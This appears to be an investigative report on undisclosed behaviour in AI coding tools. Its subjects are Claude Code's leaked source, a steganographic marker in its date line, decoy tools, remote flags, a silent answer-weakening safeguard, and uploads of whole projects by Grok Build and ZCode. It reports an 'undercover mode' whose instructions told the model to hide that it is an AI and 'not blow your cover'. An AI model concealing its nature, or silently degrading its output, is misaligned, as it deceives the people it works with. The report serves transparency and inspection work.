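The same objection applies to the 0.03% estimate, which measures how often the safeguard acts but not how often it acts on the wrong person. As mkotlikov points out, outsiders could not check the figure because Anthropic had designed the safeguard to leave no visible trace.

Hidden weakening also makes research and benchmarks less reliable. A researcher who gets poor code from Fable 5 needs to know whether the idea was bad, the model couldn't do the task, or a safeguard intervened. In the card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, while the same underlying model without those safeguards scored 88%. It adds that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and fell back to Opus 4.8, which probably explains the lower score. If the safeguards had been invisible, an outside tester would have seen only the lower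 score.

Finally, a company could extend an invisible safeguard to new topics without users seeing any more notices. mkotlikov worries that Anthropic might use the method against ordinary software companies, since its terms restrict competing products and its own product range keeps growing. Nothing in the card suggests that Anthropic planned to do this, but customers would have to trust it not to, because they would have less chance of noticing the expansion of a hidden safeguard than of a visible one.

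On balance, the critics had the better case. Hiding the safeguard may have reduced mistakes, but it also left users unable to correct them. It gave everyone doing related work a reason to distrust poor answers, even though Anthropic expected to weaken very few answers. This leaves open whether a disclosure standard should require notice of every weakened answer.

### More false positives

Anthropic warned that it expected to flag more harmless requests after the change while it improved the classifiers, because visible safeguards are easier to work around. In the revised Section 1.5, Anthropic acknowledges that it put robustness and coverage first to launch quickly, and promises to improve precision later. It still maintains that the safeguard should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

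Little public evidence shows how large the effect on users was. Anthropic removed the 0.03% estimate from Section 1.5 without replacing it. One user reported a switch to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, which sounds like a false positive, but one report can't establish the rate. The Terminal-Bench figure can't either. Anthropic didn't list that result among its revisions, so it probably reflects the three safeguards that were visible from the start. That figure does show that fallbacks can be far more common in some kinds of work than the average of under 5% of sessions suggests.

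Anthropic suspended access to the new version, Fable 5, on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to a notice in a later Claude system prompt that Willison (2026) reproduced. Complaints from June therefore cover only a few days of use.

Each new release needs a fresh comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September. Its summary again gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas. The phrase "such as" means there may be others, which is a reason to read the full section on safeguards.

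### What the documents can't reveal

Comparing documents can expose an omission or a contradiction only if the company has written the practice down somewhere. The comparison also can't confirm that the product matches the description. Readers learned from Anthropic's own statements that the hidden safeguard existed and that Anthropic had replaced it. Checking the replacement independently would require testing the model, and an effect on 0.03% of traffic would take a great many requests to detect.

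Claude Code's hidden marker was already in use when Fable 5 came out, but even a perfect comparison of the launch post and the system card would not have revealed it.

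## Reading the program that the developer ships

Everyone who installed an affected version of Claude Code had the code for its hidden marker on their computer. Outsiders with the skill and patience to read the program could find the marker without access to Anthropic's systems. Most people choosing a coding tool won't read its code, but they will come across claims by people who have. Those claims are easy to misread, partly because a feature can appear in a company's source code without reaching customers.

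### What an installed client contains

Programmers write source code with descriptive names and comments, then convert it into a form that suits the computer. Anthropic used to ship Claude Code as minified JavaScript, with the comments removed and the names shortened to fragments such as "Qr6". According to its *Changelog*, Anthropic switched on 17 April 2026 to a native binary, a file that the operating system runs directly. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, still found JavaScript embedded in a version from late June, so the switch may not have made the program much harder to read.

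The quickest way to inspect a client is to search it for readable text. Web addresses, setting names and instructions to the model often survive the conversion from source code because the program needs them. In *Claude Code's Leak*, Ong and Vikati searched Claude Code's leaked source for outside vendors' names and found more than 120 companies. A text search misses anything the developer has disguised, and it doesn't show when the program uses the text it finds.

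To read a shipped program, an inspector has to unpack its scripts and follow the logic from one function to the next. A language model can speed this up by making minified code readable, but it can also carry over a misleading name. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, on JavaScript that an off-the-shelf tool had scrambled. Inspectors should check what a function does and not rely on the name the model gives it.

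Comparing versions shows when a practice began. *cchistory* (Zechner, 2025) describes a tool that collects the system prompts and tool descriptions from successive versions of Claude Code and displays the differences. Zechner, a heavy user, built it after noticing that Claude's behaviour shifted when Anthropic changed the prompts. Minified code is harder to compare because its shortened names change between versions even if the behaviour doesn't.

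Finally, the inspector can compare the code with what the company has written about it. Anthropic's changelog is so detailed that in April 2026 it included a fix to a message that counted some emoji as several characters. Lack of space would not explain why a list this detailed left out a change to what the tool sends.

An inspector can test claims in the data-use documentation, such as the claim that usage metrics contain no code or file paths. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which summarises the documentation, says they contain no prompts either. Claude Code also removes known patterns of secrets from error reports before sending them, and sends Anthropic a copy of the conversation if the user submits feedback. The inspector can look for the code behind each of these claims.

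Other people need to be able to repeat the inspection. Thereallo, who published a detailed analysis of the marker, recorded the version number, Anthropic's digital signature and a hash (a short string calculated from the file that changes if the file does). Recording these details matters because Claude Code updates itself by default. In *I reverse engineered Claude Code*, vijaychauhanseo worked on an exact copy of the installed program and labelled each claim as directly verified or inferred. More inspectors should do this, although a "verified" label on a piece of code confirms only that the code is present.

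### The leak of 31 March 2026

On 31 March 2026 Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, noticed that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code came with a source map, a debugging file that links the converted program to its original source. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive contained about 512,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic withdrew the package, but many people had already copied the code, including Kim (2026, *The Claude Code Source Leak*).

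Anthropic told Axios that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. It called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it was introducing measures to prevent another one. According to Axios, this was the second leak of Claude Code's source in just over a year, and outsiders had already reverse-engineered the tool.

The leaked source revealed more than an installed copy because it kept the original names and comments and included code that customers never received. According to finisky, Anthropic builds the staff and public versions of Claude Code from the same source, which has a constant that identifies staff builds. For the public version, the build software sets this constant to false and deletes any code that could run only if it were true.

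So each feature in the leak could be running for customers, present in their copies but off until Anthropic enabled it remotely, or missing from their copies altogether. Many press accounts didn't distinguish between these cases.

| Feature | Status at the time of the leak |
|---|---|
| Detecting words of frustration | Active for customers |
| A fuller classification of mood | Anthropic employees only |
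| Fetching remote flags at start-up | Active for customers by default |
| Clearing old command output after an idle hour | In customers' copies, but off unless Anthropic enabled it |
| Decoy tools against distillation | In the source, which doesn't show whose sessions received them |
| Kairos, an assistant that keeps working in the background | Disabled in the public build |
| Undercover mode | Anthropic's internal builds only |

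### Swearing at the tool

Claude Code used a fixed list of patterns, not AI, to search users' prompts for phrases such as "wtf", "so frustrating" and "this sucks". If it found a match, it marked the prompt as negative in the usage analytics. Kim told Scientific American that the result didn't change the model's answers and measured whether users were getting more or less frustrated from one release to the next.

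Futurism reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied to a developer's post about this feature and confirmed that the team used the signal and displayed it on a dashboard. His confirmation is better evidence than the code. The developer who wrote the post found that the fuller mood classification was for employees only.

The feature also shows how an accurate statement can give users the wrong impression. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* summarises documentation which says that metrics never contain prompts. This is accurate, because a note that a prompt was negative doesn't contain the prompt itself. But a user who read the statement probably wouldn't expect Claude Code to scan each prompt for swearing and report the result.

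The harm from one yes-or-no signal is small. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, was more concerned about how companies use such signals later, telling Scientific American that data collected for one purpose can spread to other parts of a product in ways users didn't expect. Someone reading the client's code can't check for this, because any later use would happen on Anthropic's servers.

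### Decoy tools

The leaked source included code for adding fake tools to the list of tools that Claude Code sends to the model. Apidog, a developer software company, described this as a defence against distillation. If a rival trained its own model on recorded Claude Code traffic, that model would learn from descriptions of tools that don't exist.

*Claude Code Source Leak* (Vazquez-Elsayed, 2026) treats the decoys as a reason for engineering teams to demand more openness from the makers of coding agents. This has some merit, because the decoys would mislead a user who studies the traffic to learn what the tool can do, as well as the rival. But they are not evidence that Claude Code collected extra data about users, and the source alone can't show how often Anthropic used them, or for whom.

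### Remote flags as evidence

Companies that run websites routinely use remote flags to release a feature gradually or to switch off one that breaks. *Transparency & Trust*, an analysis of Claude Code version 2.1.88, found that the agent fetched its flags from an outside service, GrowthBook, each time it started. The flags could change how the agent planned its work, which instructions it used to summarise a long conversation, and whether it offered certain features. One flag could disable the mode in which the agent acts without asking permission, even if the user had chosen that mode.

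The analysis is sometimes imprecise about numbers. Its headings give 757 as the number of feature flags and also as the number of telemetry events, but according to the text, 757 is the number of distinct names for both together, so there must be fewer flags. Many of the names are codenames such as "marble anvil", which give an outsider little idea of what the flag does.

A flag in the code is good evidence that the company can change a behaviour remotely, but weak evidence that it has done so. For example, d4rkp4ttern, a Hacker News user who examined the code, found that Claude Code could clear old command output from the conversation after an hour of inactivity, to reduce processing. The setting was off by default, but Anthropic could turn it on for particular accounts. Two people with identical copies could therefore get different behaviour, and neither could tell from the code which behaviour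 they had.

Experiments in Claude Code can confuse even Anthropic's engineers. In an engineering post about one bug, Anthropic explained that two unrelated experiments had made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other hid the bug in most sessions. The team needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Outsiders can't see which experiments are running, so they have much less chance of explaining why a tool behaved oddly.

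According to the handbook, users can stop Claude Code from fetching flags by turning off telemetry, but this can make other features unavailable, including the one for controlling a session remotely. In April, Anthropic fixed a problem that had kept reusable text in the server's cache for five minutes instead of an hour when subscribers turned telemetry off. Anthropic listed the fix in its changelog, but someone who had just opted out of telemetry would have had little reason to look there for the cause of the problem.

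Claude Code is more open about some remote changes. Employers can manage settings on their staff's copies, and the program checks for new ones every hour. If a new setting is potentially dangerous, such as one that sends requests to a different server, the program opens a window and the user must approve the setting before continuing. According to *Transparency & Trust*, Anthropic's own flags could change the agent's behaviour without notifying anyone. A pop-up for every flag would be too disruptive, but the program could show a readable list of active flags without interrupting users.

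### What undercover mode did

When Anthropic's staff used Claude Code on public software projects, undercover mode removed the line that normally credits Claude as co-author and the "Generated with Claude Code" footer on proposed changes. It also removed the model's name from the system prompt and instructed the model not to "blow your cover".

The mode was on unless the project matched a built-in list of Anthropic's private repositories (roughly twenty to thirty, according to finisky). Staff could force it on but not off. It was designed this way because a missing credit does little damage, whereas an unreleased model's name that enters a public project's history stays there permanently.

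The mode's instructions told the model never to include "any mention that you are an AI", according to users who quoted them in the Hacker News discussion that d4rkp4ttern joined. This went beyond protecting Anthropic's secrets, which some people concluded was the mode's only purpose, because Anthropic could have removed the codenames and left a general credit to Claude.

Other accounts made the opposite mistake of implying that customers had the mode. *Inside Claude Code*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, described it as something Claude Code "has". WaveSpeed's *Claude Code Undercover Mode* argued that removing the credits set Claude Code apart from most major coding tools, which leave them in. That comparison holds for Anthropic's staff version but not for the version customers get. finisky's account is more convincing because it identifies the build constant and explains how the build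 software deletes the code. Readers can also check it by searching a public copy for the mode's instructions.

Anthropic documented a setting that let customers remove the credit from their own work. Some customers would rather not advertise a product in their project's history, and others use their own label. They choose to remove the credit, whereas Anthropic's staff could not choose to keep it in a public project. The person receiving the code is equally uninformed in both cases, which is a matter for rules on labelling AI-written code.

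### The marker in the date line

The people who studied the leaked source couldn't have found the hidden marker, because the leak exposed version 2.1.88 and the marker first appeared in 2.1.91. Anthropic released that version on 2 April, two days after the leak. The marker went unnoticed until the end of June. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, with exposing it first. On 30 June, Thereallo published the code from version 2.1.196 in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*.

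Claude Code has a setting for the address of the server it sends requests to. Most people leave it alone, and their requests go to Anthropic. Some companies set it to their own gateway, and customers of unauthorised resellers set it to the reseller's server. The marker code checked this setting first. If the setting was empty or contained Anthropic's address, the code stopped and the system prompt contained an ordinary sentence, such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30."

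With any other address, the code made two checks:

1. It compared the address with a list of 147 domains and a list of 11 keywords. The domains included Chinese technology companies and services that appeared to resell Claude. The keywords included the names of Chinese AI developers, such as "deepseek" and "moonshot". The result determined which of four nearly identical apostrophes appeared in "Today's".
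2. It checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi. If so, it replaced the hyphens in the date with slashes.

Four possible apostrophes and two date formats make eight combinations, or three bits of information. Schmalbach ran the function on its own with sample addresses. It produced a date with slashes and the apostrophe for a match on both lists when given a made-up address at deepseek.cn and a computer set to Shanghai time.

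The first entry in the domain list was "cn", and the code that Thereallo published matched any address ending in a listed domain, so it flagged every address in China's national domain. That would have included a Chinese company's internal gateway even if it had no connection to resale or distillation. If a European company used an unlisted gateway, the code would have checked its address but sent the ordinary sentence.

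Anthropic had lightly scrambled both lists, so a plain text search wouldn't find the names. An inspector had to find the function that built the date and work out why such a simple task used a hidden list of Chinese companies.

In Thereallo's excerpt, the program also adds the user's email address to the system prompt, in plain English, if it has one. An email address reveals much more about a person than three bits do, but Anthropic did not try to disguise it.

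### Confirmation and removal

The evidence that the marker existed is strong. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* reports that Adnane Khan, a security researcher, independently confirmed it in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. Schmalbach compared versions and found that the marker began in 2.1.91, which called the marker function where 2.1.90 had simply inserted the date. Schmalbach also found the function in 2.1.92 and 2.1.196. It was probably in every release between those two, though neither Khan nor Schmalbach reported checking them all.

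Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, then confirmed the marker on X. The Decoder quotes him calling it "an experiment we launched in March", meant to counter resale and distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger measures and had "actually been meaning to take this down for a while". He expected the next day's release to remove it completely.

The Decoder and Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, both quote Anthropic on a March experiment, although Agentpedia says that no source does. The March date is slightly odd, because the first public version with the marker came out on 2 April. The experiment may have started inside the company, or Shihipar may have been speaking imprecisely. The April release rules out Malwarebytes's suggestion that US export controls imposed on 12 June may have prompted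 the marker.

Anthropic's motive is plausible. The company's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, all of them on the keyword list, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The Decoder found no mention of the check in the changelog for 2.1.91, the release that introduced it, and Agentpedia reports that the notes for the release that removed it don't mention the removal either. Without outside inspection, even users who read every changelog entry would not have learned that the marker existed.

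It isn't clear which release removed the function. Agentpedia names 2.1.197 and dates it to the early hours of 1 July. But Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.197* (2026), an outside summary of that version, dates it to 29 June, before Shihipar promised the removal. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) dates the next version to 1 July, which would fit his promise better. Schmalbach found that 2.1.196 was still the current version on 30 June, which supports Agentpedia's date. Someone with copies of both versions could settle the matter by checking each for the function.

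Neither of the Tech Dev Notes summaries mentions the marker, although one of the two releases presumably removed it. Both summaries list new settings and prompt changes in general terms. Such summaries are useful for following a product but can easily omit a change to one punctuation mark.

The marker was narrower than headlines suggested. Belanger's article for Ars Technica opens by describing a tracker that monitored Claude Code users in China. But the code added no marker for a user in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic, because it never reached the time zone check. Schmalbach also found that this code didn't look up the user's public internet address or check for a VPN.

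The marker still led Alibaba to ban its employees from using Claude Code at work. The company's memo cited "back-door risks," a term that suggests a hidden way into the user's computer, but nobody found one. Schmalbach's "covert route fingerprinting" is a better description. Thereallo said the feature was not malicious, but argued that hiding it made Anthropic's other privacy claims harder to believe. This seems right, because users who learned that Anthropic had deliberately disguised the signal had reason to wonder what else it might disguise.

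### Capability and use

Code in an installed client shows what the program can do under certain conditions, but often not how frequently those conditions arise. People who report findings tend to skip checking the frequency.

For example, *Transparency & Trust* lists an Anthropic address that receives full conversation transcripts. The address shows that the client can upload a transcript, but not when it does. The handbook describes users sending one through commands such as the one for feedback, which is very different from the tool uploading every conversation. The inspector would have to trace what triggers the upload, then watch whether it happens without the user asking.

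The same analysis warns that Claude Code reads 447 environment variables, which are named values that programs can look up. Some people keep passwords in them. But the settings that turn off telemetry and error reports are also environment variables, so Claude Code has to read some of them to apply the user's choices. Reading many variables is not evidence that it sends their contents anywhere.

A mismatch between code and documentation can also have an innocent explanation. *Transparency & Trust* lists Segment and Datadog among the services that received telemetry from version 2.1.88. Anthropic's data usage page lists Sentry instead. The company may have changed suppliers between the dates of the two lists, or the analysis may have included code that no longer ran. A recording of the traffic from a known version would be much better evidence than either list.

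A harder limit is that the shipped program doesn't show what happens on the developer's servers. Inspectors know exactly how the marker encoded an address, but not what Anthropic did when a marked request arrived. It might have counted such requests, investigated the accounts or blocked them. Penligent, a security company, notes that Anthropic has not published a technical account of how its servers processed the marker or how long it kept the data.

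Some marked requests may never have reached Anthropic. Schmalbach reported capturing no live traffic. Anthropic could read the marker if the custom address belonged to a reseller that passed requests on to Claude, but if the address belonged to a company that answered with its own model, only that company received the marker.

Publishing the client's source would remove the need for reverse engineering, but the servers would remain just as hidden.

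### The bias towards much-inspected tools

Claude Code appears in more of these findings than any other coding tool, but that doesn't show that Anthropic hides more than its competitors. Outsiders have tracked the tool's prompts since at least August 2025 and have had half a million lines of readable source since March 2026, and they found a detail as small as a changed apostrophe. A practice that small could go unnoticed for years in a less popular tool.

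The number of findings is also a poor measure of how serious they are. Grok Build uploaded whole repositories, which put far more at risk than three bits about a server address. Counting each as one undisclosed practice would make the two companies look equally bad.

Commercial interests add to the imbalance. Companies and developers with something to sell have more reason to examine the market leader than an obscure tool, because a post about a famous product attracts readers. Schmalbach's article ends with an advertisement for his own coding agent, and Vazquez-Elsayed writes for a company that sells automated code review. This doesn't make their findings wrong, and others confirmed Schmalbach's.

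To compare tools fairly, reviewers would run the same checks on each one and record the version, the methods and the time spent. A tool that passed a thorough inspection would then deserve more trust than one nobody had examined, even though neither would have any reported problems.

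## Recording the data that leaves the user's machine

To find out what a client sends, a tester has to record its traffic while it is in use, because reading the code shows only what it could send. Recording takes free software, a few hours and some comfort with the command line, but no reverse engineering. In July 2026, cereblab exposed Grok Build's uploads this way.

People who find an upload often claim more than their evidence supports. Four claims are easy to run together:

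| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The tool staged the data (prepared a package for upload) | The package on the user's disk | Upload code in the client |
| The tool sent the data | A recorded request that contains the data | A package on the disk, or one that has disappeared from it |
| The company stored the data | The company's admission, or a reply from its storage server accepting the upload | A request with no record of the reply |
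| The company trained a model on the data | The company's admission or internal records | Proof of storage |

Even an accepted upload doesn't show how long the company kept the data, since the server could have deleted it a minute later.

### Setting up the test

To read a coding tool's encrypted traffic, a tester needs a proxy, a program that sits between the tool and the internet and presents its own certificate in place of the company's. If the user has set the computer to trust that certificate, the proxy can decrypt each message, save a copy and pass it on. cereblab used mitmproxy, a free proxy, on a Mac. Some programs accept only their maker's certificate, so this method fails unless the tester modifies them. Grok Build accepted the proxy's certificate.

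The procedure has seven steps:

1. Create a throwaway project that contains nothing real. Put a different canary (a unique made-up string) in every file, including a file of fake passwords and at least one file that the agent will have no reason to open.
2. Write down the client's version number and hash, and turn off automatic updates.
3. Route the tool through the proxy. For every request, log the server's address, the size and the server's reply, and save the contents.
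4. Give the agent an ordinary task. The canaries from the files it opens should appear in the traffic to the model.
5. Start a new session for the control run. Tell the agent to reply "OK" and not to read any files. It needs none of the project's files for this, so any that leave the machine are going for some other reason.
6. Repeat both runs with each privacy setting on and off, changing one setting at a time.
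7. Unpack any archives in the recordings, search everything for the canaries, and save the files with a hash of each.

The unpacking in step 7 matters because a text search can't find a canary inside compressed or encrypted data. Finding a canary in the recording proves that its file left the machine, but not finding it proves very little if the recording contains a large upload that nobody could open.

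Testers can add canaries to answer questions that cereblab had to leave open. One could go in a file that the project tells Git, the standard system for recording a project's history, to ignore. Another could have the format of a real access key, because cereblab's fake passwords were obvious dummy text and the test couldn't show whether Grok Build removes keys that it recognises by their format.

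Step 6 is easy to get wrong. A GitHub user, wetlink, tested two settings in Grok Build's configuration file from a terminal where existing environment variables overrode the file. In a comment on cereblab's analysis, wetlink reported that the program ignored the settings. They worked in a clean terminal, and wetlink posted a correction the same day. Without the correction, other users might have dismissed two working controls.

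The hashes in step 7 would reveal later changes to a recording, but they don't show that the original was genuine. A second person repeating the test on another machine would be much better evidence of that.

### What Grok Build sent

cereblab tested version 0.2.93 with a consumer login. When the agent read the file of fake passwords, it sent them to the model word for word. It also put them in an archive of the session, which it uploaded to storage. cereblab accepted that any cloud-based agent has to send the code it works on. The objections were that Grok Build sent passwords without removing them, kept a copy, and didn't mention the storage in the setup instructions.

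The larger finding came from a 12 GB project filled with random files. Random data doesn't compress, so the size of an upload gives a fair idea of how much of the project is in it. In a single session, cereblab recorded this traffic:

| Destination | Requests | Bytes sent |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 5 | 196,705 (192 KB) |
| Storage | 73 chunks of about 75 MB | 5,476,083,317 (5.10 GiB) |

Dividing the second figure by the first gives the ratio:

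5,476,083,317 ÷ 196,705 ≈ 27,800

cereblab didn't save the prompt for this session, which would normally be a serious gap in a test of what the agent had been asked to do. Here it hardly matters, because no prompt could have made the agent read gigabytes of files while sending only 192 KB to the model. The upload must have been separate from the agent's reading.

The uploads also did not depend on whether the user got an answer. During the session, the free account ran out of its model allowance, and the server began refusing requests to the model. The storage server accepted 76 more uploads at or after the first of these refusals.

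The volume of data showed that much of the project was leaving the machine, but not whether any particular file was. In an early control run, cereblab told the agent to read nothing, then searched the traffic to the model for the canary in an unopened file. The canary wasn't there, but it could still have been in the storage upload, which cereblab couldn't decompress.

In a later run, cereblab planted a canary in a file in a small real project and again told the agent to reply "OK" without opening anything. Grok Build uploaded a 152 KB Git bundle, a single file containing a project and its history. cereblab unpacked it with the ordinary Git command for copying a project and found the file the agent had never read, with the canary in it. The bundle held 47 files and all four of the project's recorded changes. cereblab got the same result with a second, unrelated project.

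A Git bundle contains only files that someone has committed to the project's history, so it would have left out a password file that Git ignores. But Grok Build didn't always use bundles. wetlink, who had the identical program on another Mac, found 339 log entries for queued uploads of compressed archives, and one session covered the whole home folder. Willison quotes a user who ran the tool in their home folder and reported seeing it upload SSH keys, a password manager's database, documents and photos. Most people don't keep their home folder in Git, so Grok Build presumably packed those files some other way. Nobody seems to have published a recording that shows exactly what such an archive contained.

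A coding agent doesn't need to do any of this to work. In cereblab's comparison of other tools, which The Hacker News summarised, Claude Code and Codex sent no project bundle. Google's Gemini tool sent none while idle, but its usage limit cut off the test on a realistic task, so its result is incomplete.

### "Improve the model"

cereblab had switched off "Improve the model" before the run that produced the first bundle. Grok Build uploaded the project anyway, and xAI's server was still sending the client a setting that read "trace_upload_enabled: true".

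The recordings with the switch on and off came from different projects and different kinds of account, so they don't rule out that the switch had some effect on the traffic. A stricter test would have changed only the switch. But a worried user needed to know whether turning the switch off prevented uploads, and one upload with it off is enough to show that it didn't.

cereblab concluded that the switch controlled whether xAI could train on the data, so the label "Improve the model" was roughly accurate. According to The Hacker News, the visible settings had no separate switch for the upload. A user who sees one switch about data and turns it off will probably assume that their code stays on their machine. Before the test, a tester should therefore write down what an ordinary user would expect from each label, then compare the traffic with both that expectation and the company's definition.

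### What cereblab didn't prove, and one withdrawn claim

cereblab published a list of things the test had not shown. The most important was training. The recordings show that xAI's storage server accepted the data, and they can't show what xAI did with it afterwards.

The list also covers gaps in the evidence:

- cereblab stopped recording the 12 GB project partway through, so nobody knows whether the whole project would have gone through.
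- Smaller projects of 64 MB, 600 MB and 3 GB produced uploads too, but cereblab didn't keep those logs.
- cereblab looked for a description of the uploads only in the install script and quickstart guide, and xAI may have described them elsewhere.
- Other accounts or configurations might have behaved differently.

cereblab also withdrew an earlier conclusion that the large packages had failed to upload and that Grok Build had deleted them from the disk. That conclusion rested on nettop, a Mac utility that shows how much data each running program sends. cereblab had pointed it at one process, which sent less than 1 MB. But Grok Build used a separate process for uploads, and some of the data went straight to Google's addresses instead of through xAI's server. The measurement was accurate for the process it covered and missed nearly all of the traffic.

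In an earlier draft, cereblab made the opposite mistake, taking the disappearance of packages from Grok Build's upload folder as proof that the tool had sent them. The tool also discards packages when it gives up on sending them, so the final version doesn't use their disappearance as evidence.

Like nettop, a proxy can miss some traffic. cereblab directed Grok Build to the proxy through an environment variable, which a program can ignore for some of its connections. Testers can check for missed traffic by comparing the proxy's total with the amount the whole computer sent during the session. If the computer sent several gigabytes more, the proxy has probably missed something.

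### xAI's response

On 13 July the same version of Grok Build stopped uploading. The Hacker News reports that cereblab retested it six times and saw no storage uploads, and that the server was now sending a setting that disabled them. A second developer found the same setting on his account. xAI made the change with a remote flag, so users didn't have to install anything. A separate analysis found the upload code still present in version 0.2.99, so xAI could turn uploads back on the same way.

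Anyone who first ran the test after 13 July would have found nothing wrong. The recordings from before that date are therefore the best evidence of the original behaviour, and a tester who plans to publish should finish all the runs before contacting the company or the press.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, responded in several ways:

- Elon Musk promised that the company would delete all the data it had already uploaded. Axios reported the promise in *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). On 14 July cereblab noted that nobody had confirmed the deletion was complete.
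- xAI pointed consumers to a "/privacy" command, the new option that limits retention but not sending.
- It announced that it had turned off retention by default for all users from 12 July.
- It released Grok Build's code. Willison found remnants of the upload system in it, including a function that now simply returns an error. How much a release like this proves about the installed program is a separate problem.

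By promising to delete the data, xAI in effect admitted that it had kept some. But deletion doesn't make an exposed password safe again. The Hacker News advised users to replace any password or key that Grok Build could have sent, including ones they had removed from the project but left in its history. xAI had still not explained why it uploaded whole projects by default, how long it kept them or how many people were affected.

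In the thread announcing the code release, which Willison quotes, xAI also wrote, "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." That claim is hard to reconcile with cereblab's bundle, which left the machine while "Improve the model" was switched off.

The statement that "data upload was disabled" is true if it refers only to certain users. wetlink found that Grok Build's "disable_codebase_upload" setting blocked whole-project uploads even when another setting was meant to force them on, so users who had found this setting and added it to the right file would have prevented those uploads. xAI also said that it never stored code from business customers with a zero-retention agreement. cereblab's recordings don't contradict the statement if it refers only to these two groups.

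Musk's version is harder to defend. The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* quotes him as saying that "your privacy settings are always respected". Most users would count "Improve the model" as a privacy setting. It may have controlled training as xAI intended, but xAI reassured users about training when they were asking about uploads. That may or may not count as deceptive in law.

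### A package on a full disk

ZCode, the coding tool from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), came under scrutiny in September after a developer who was short of disk space found that its folder had grown to more than 700 MB on a laptop with a 256 GB drive. The folder contained a 313 MB encrypted file. The developer, who publishes as ferstar (2026), described the discovery in *Inside ZCode*.

A status file beside it explained what it was. ZCode had scanned a commercial project, packed about 345 MB of it for upload, and tried to send the package 564 times without success. DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026) gives ferstar's breakdown of the 42,411 files on the package's list:

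| Part of the package | Share |
|---|---|
| Cached copies of large files (Git LFS) | 56.8% |
| The stored history of changes | 29.6% |
| Logs of local Git operations | 0.2% |
| Current source code and documents | about 13.4% |

The first three rows add up to 86.6%, the share of the package that came from Git's own folder. Most reports describe this figure as project history. It is easy to misread as the share of the project's history that ZCode took, and 林 and 郑 use it in both senses in their Wallstreetcn article.

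The history was also the most sensitive part. ZCode had a filter to leave out files such as private keys and a limit of 1 MB per file, but according to 林 and 郑, it let everything in Git's folder through before applying either rule. A password that a programmer had deleted years ago could still be in the package.

A decrypting proxy would have been much less useful with ZCode than it was with Grok Build, because ZCode encrypted the package on the user's machine before sending it, and only Z.ai's server could decrypt it. Recording the traffic would have revealed the package's size and destination but not its contents. ferstar learned more by reading the list of files that ZCode had left on the disk and reverse-engineering the client. Testers should therefore check a tool's working folders as well as its traffic, and do so during the run in case the tool deletes its files afterwards.

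ZCode had two settings that seemed relevant, "optimise experience" (优化体验) and "repository snapshot index" (仓库快照索引). ferstar compared both with the code and found that the first controlled only whether Z.ai could train on the data, and the second only whether the server made a searchable index of a package after receiving it. ZCode packed and uploaded the data regardless of either setting, as long as the user was logged in. When ferstar deleted the 313 MB file by hand, ZCode rebuilt it within half an hour.

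The second label is more misleading than "Improve the model", because a user could reasonably think that a switch for a "snapshot index" controls the snapshots, and turn it off to keep the project on their machine. However, the evidence about ZCode's switches comes from reading the code, whereas cereblab had recorded an actual upload with the switch off, which leaves less room for a mistake about how the program behaves when it runs.

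### How much ZCode sent

The 313 MB package never left ferstar's laptop. It proves only that ZCode staged a commercial project and kept trying to send it, so headlines that described the code as uploaded were exaggerated.

ferstar then tried a small public project. Huxiu's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026) reports that Z.ai's server accepted a package covering 538 files, which came to about 15 KB after compression and encryption. That works out at less than 30 bytes per file. Either the files were tiny or the package held only the changes since an earlier one, so this test shows that the server accepted uploads but is weak evidence that it received an entire project.

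A second developer, Feng Ruohang, repeated part of the investigation on his own Mac. He examined the records for four projects and found at least one package marked as accepted, according to 林 and 郑. The client's code adds that mark only after the server confirms the upload. The replication is partial because it relies on the client's own record and not on captured traffic.

Feng also found that each time the user sent a prompt, ZCode asked the server for permission to upload, and collected the data only if the server granted it. Finding no uploads from one account therefore doesn't show that the tool never uploads data.

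Many users drew stronger conclusions about their own projects. Nearly 400 developers joined groups to seek redress, and one company, Chengming Technology, sent Z.ai a public letter with 12 challenges. Chengming later withdrew the letter and admitted errors in its evidence and overstated wording (DoNews, *近400人维权、股价下跌，智谱ZCode陷入信任危机的72小时*, 2026). The report doesn't specify which claims were wrong. Mistakes are easy to make here, because a package on the disk looks the same to its owner whether or not an earlier copy reached the server.

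### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai apologised on 18 September, the day ferstar's article appeared. The company blamed a "codebase indexing" feature, which was meant to help users build an index on their own machines and return to earlier versions of their work. One part of the feature, Repo Wiki, wrote a project's documentation in the cloud and could trigger an upload. Z.ai had switched it on by default at launch. The company said it destroyed the data as soon as it had produced the wiki pages.

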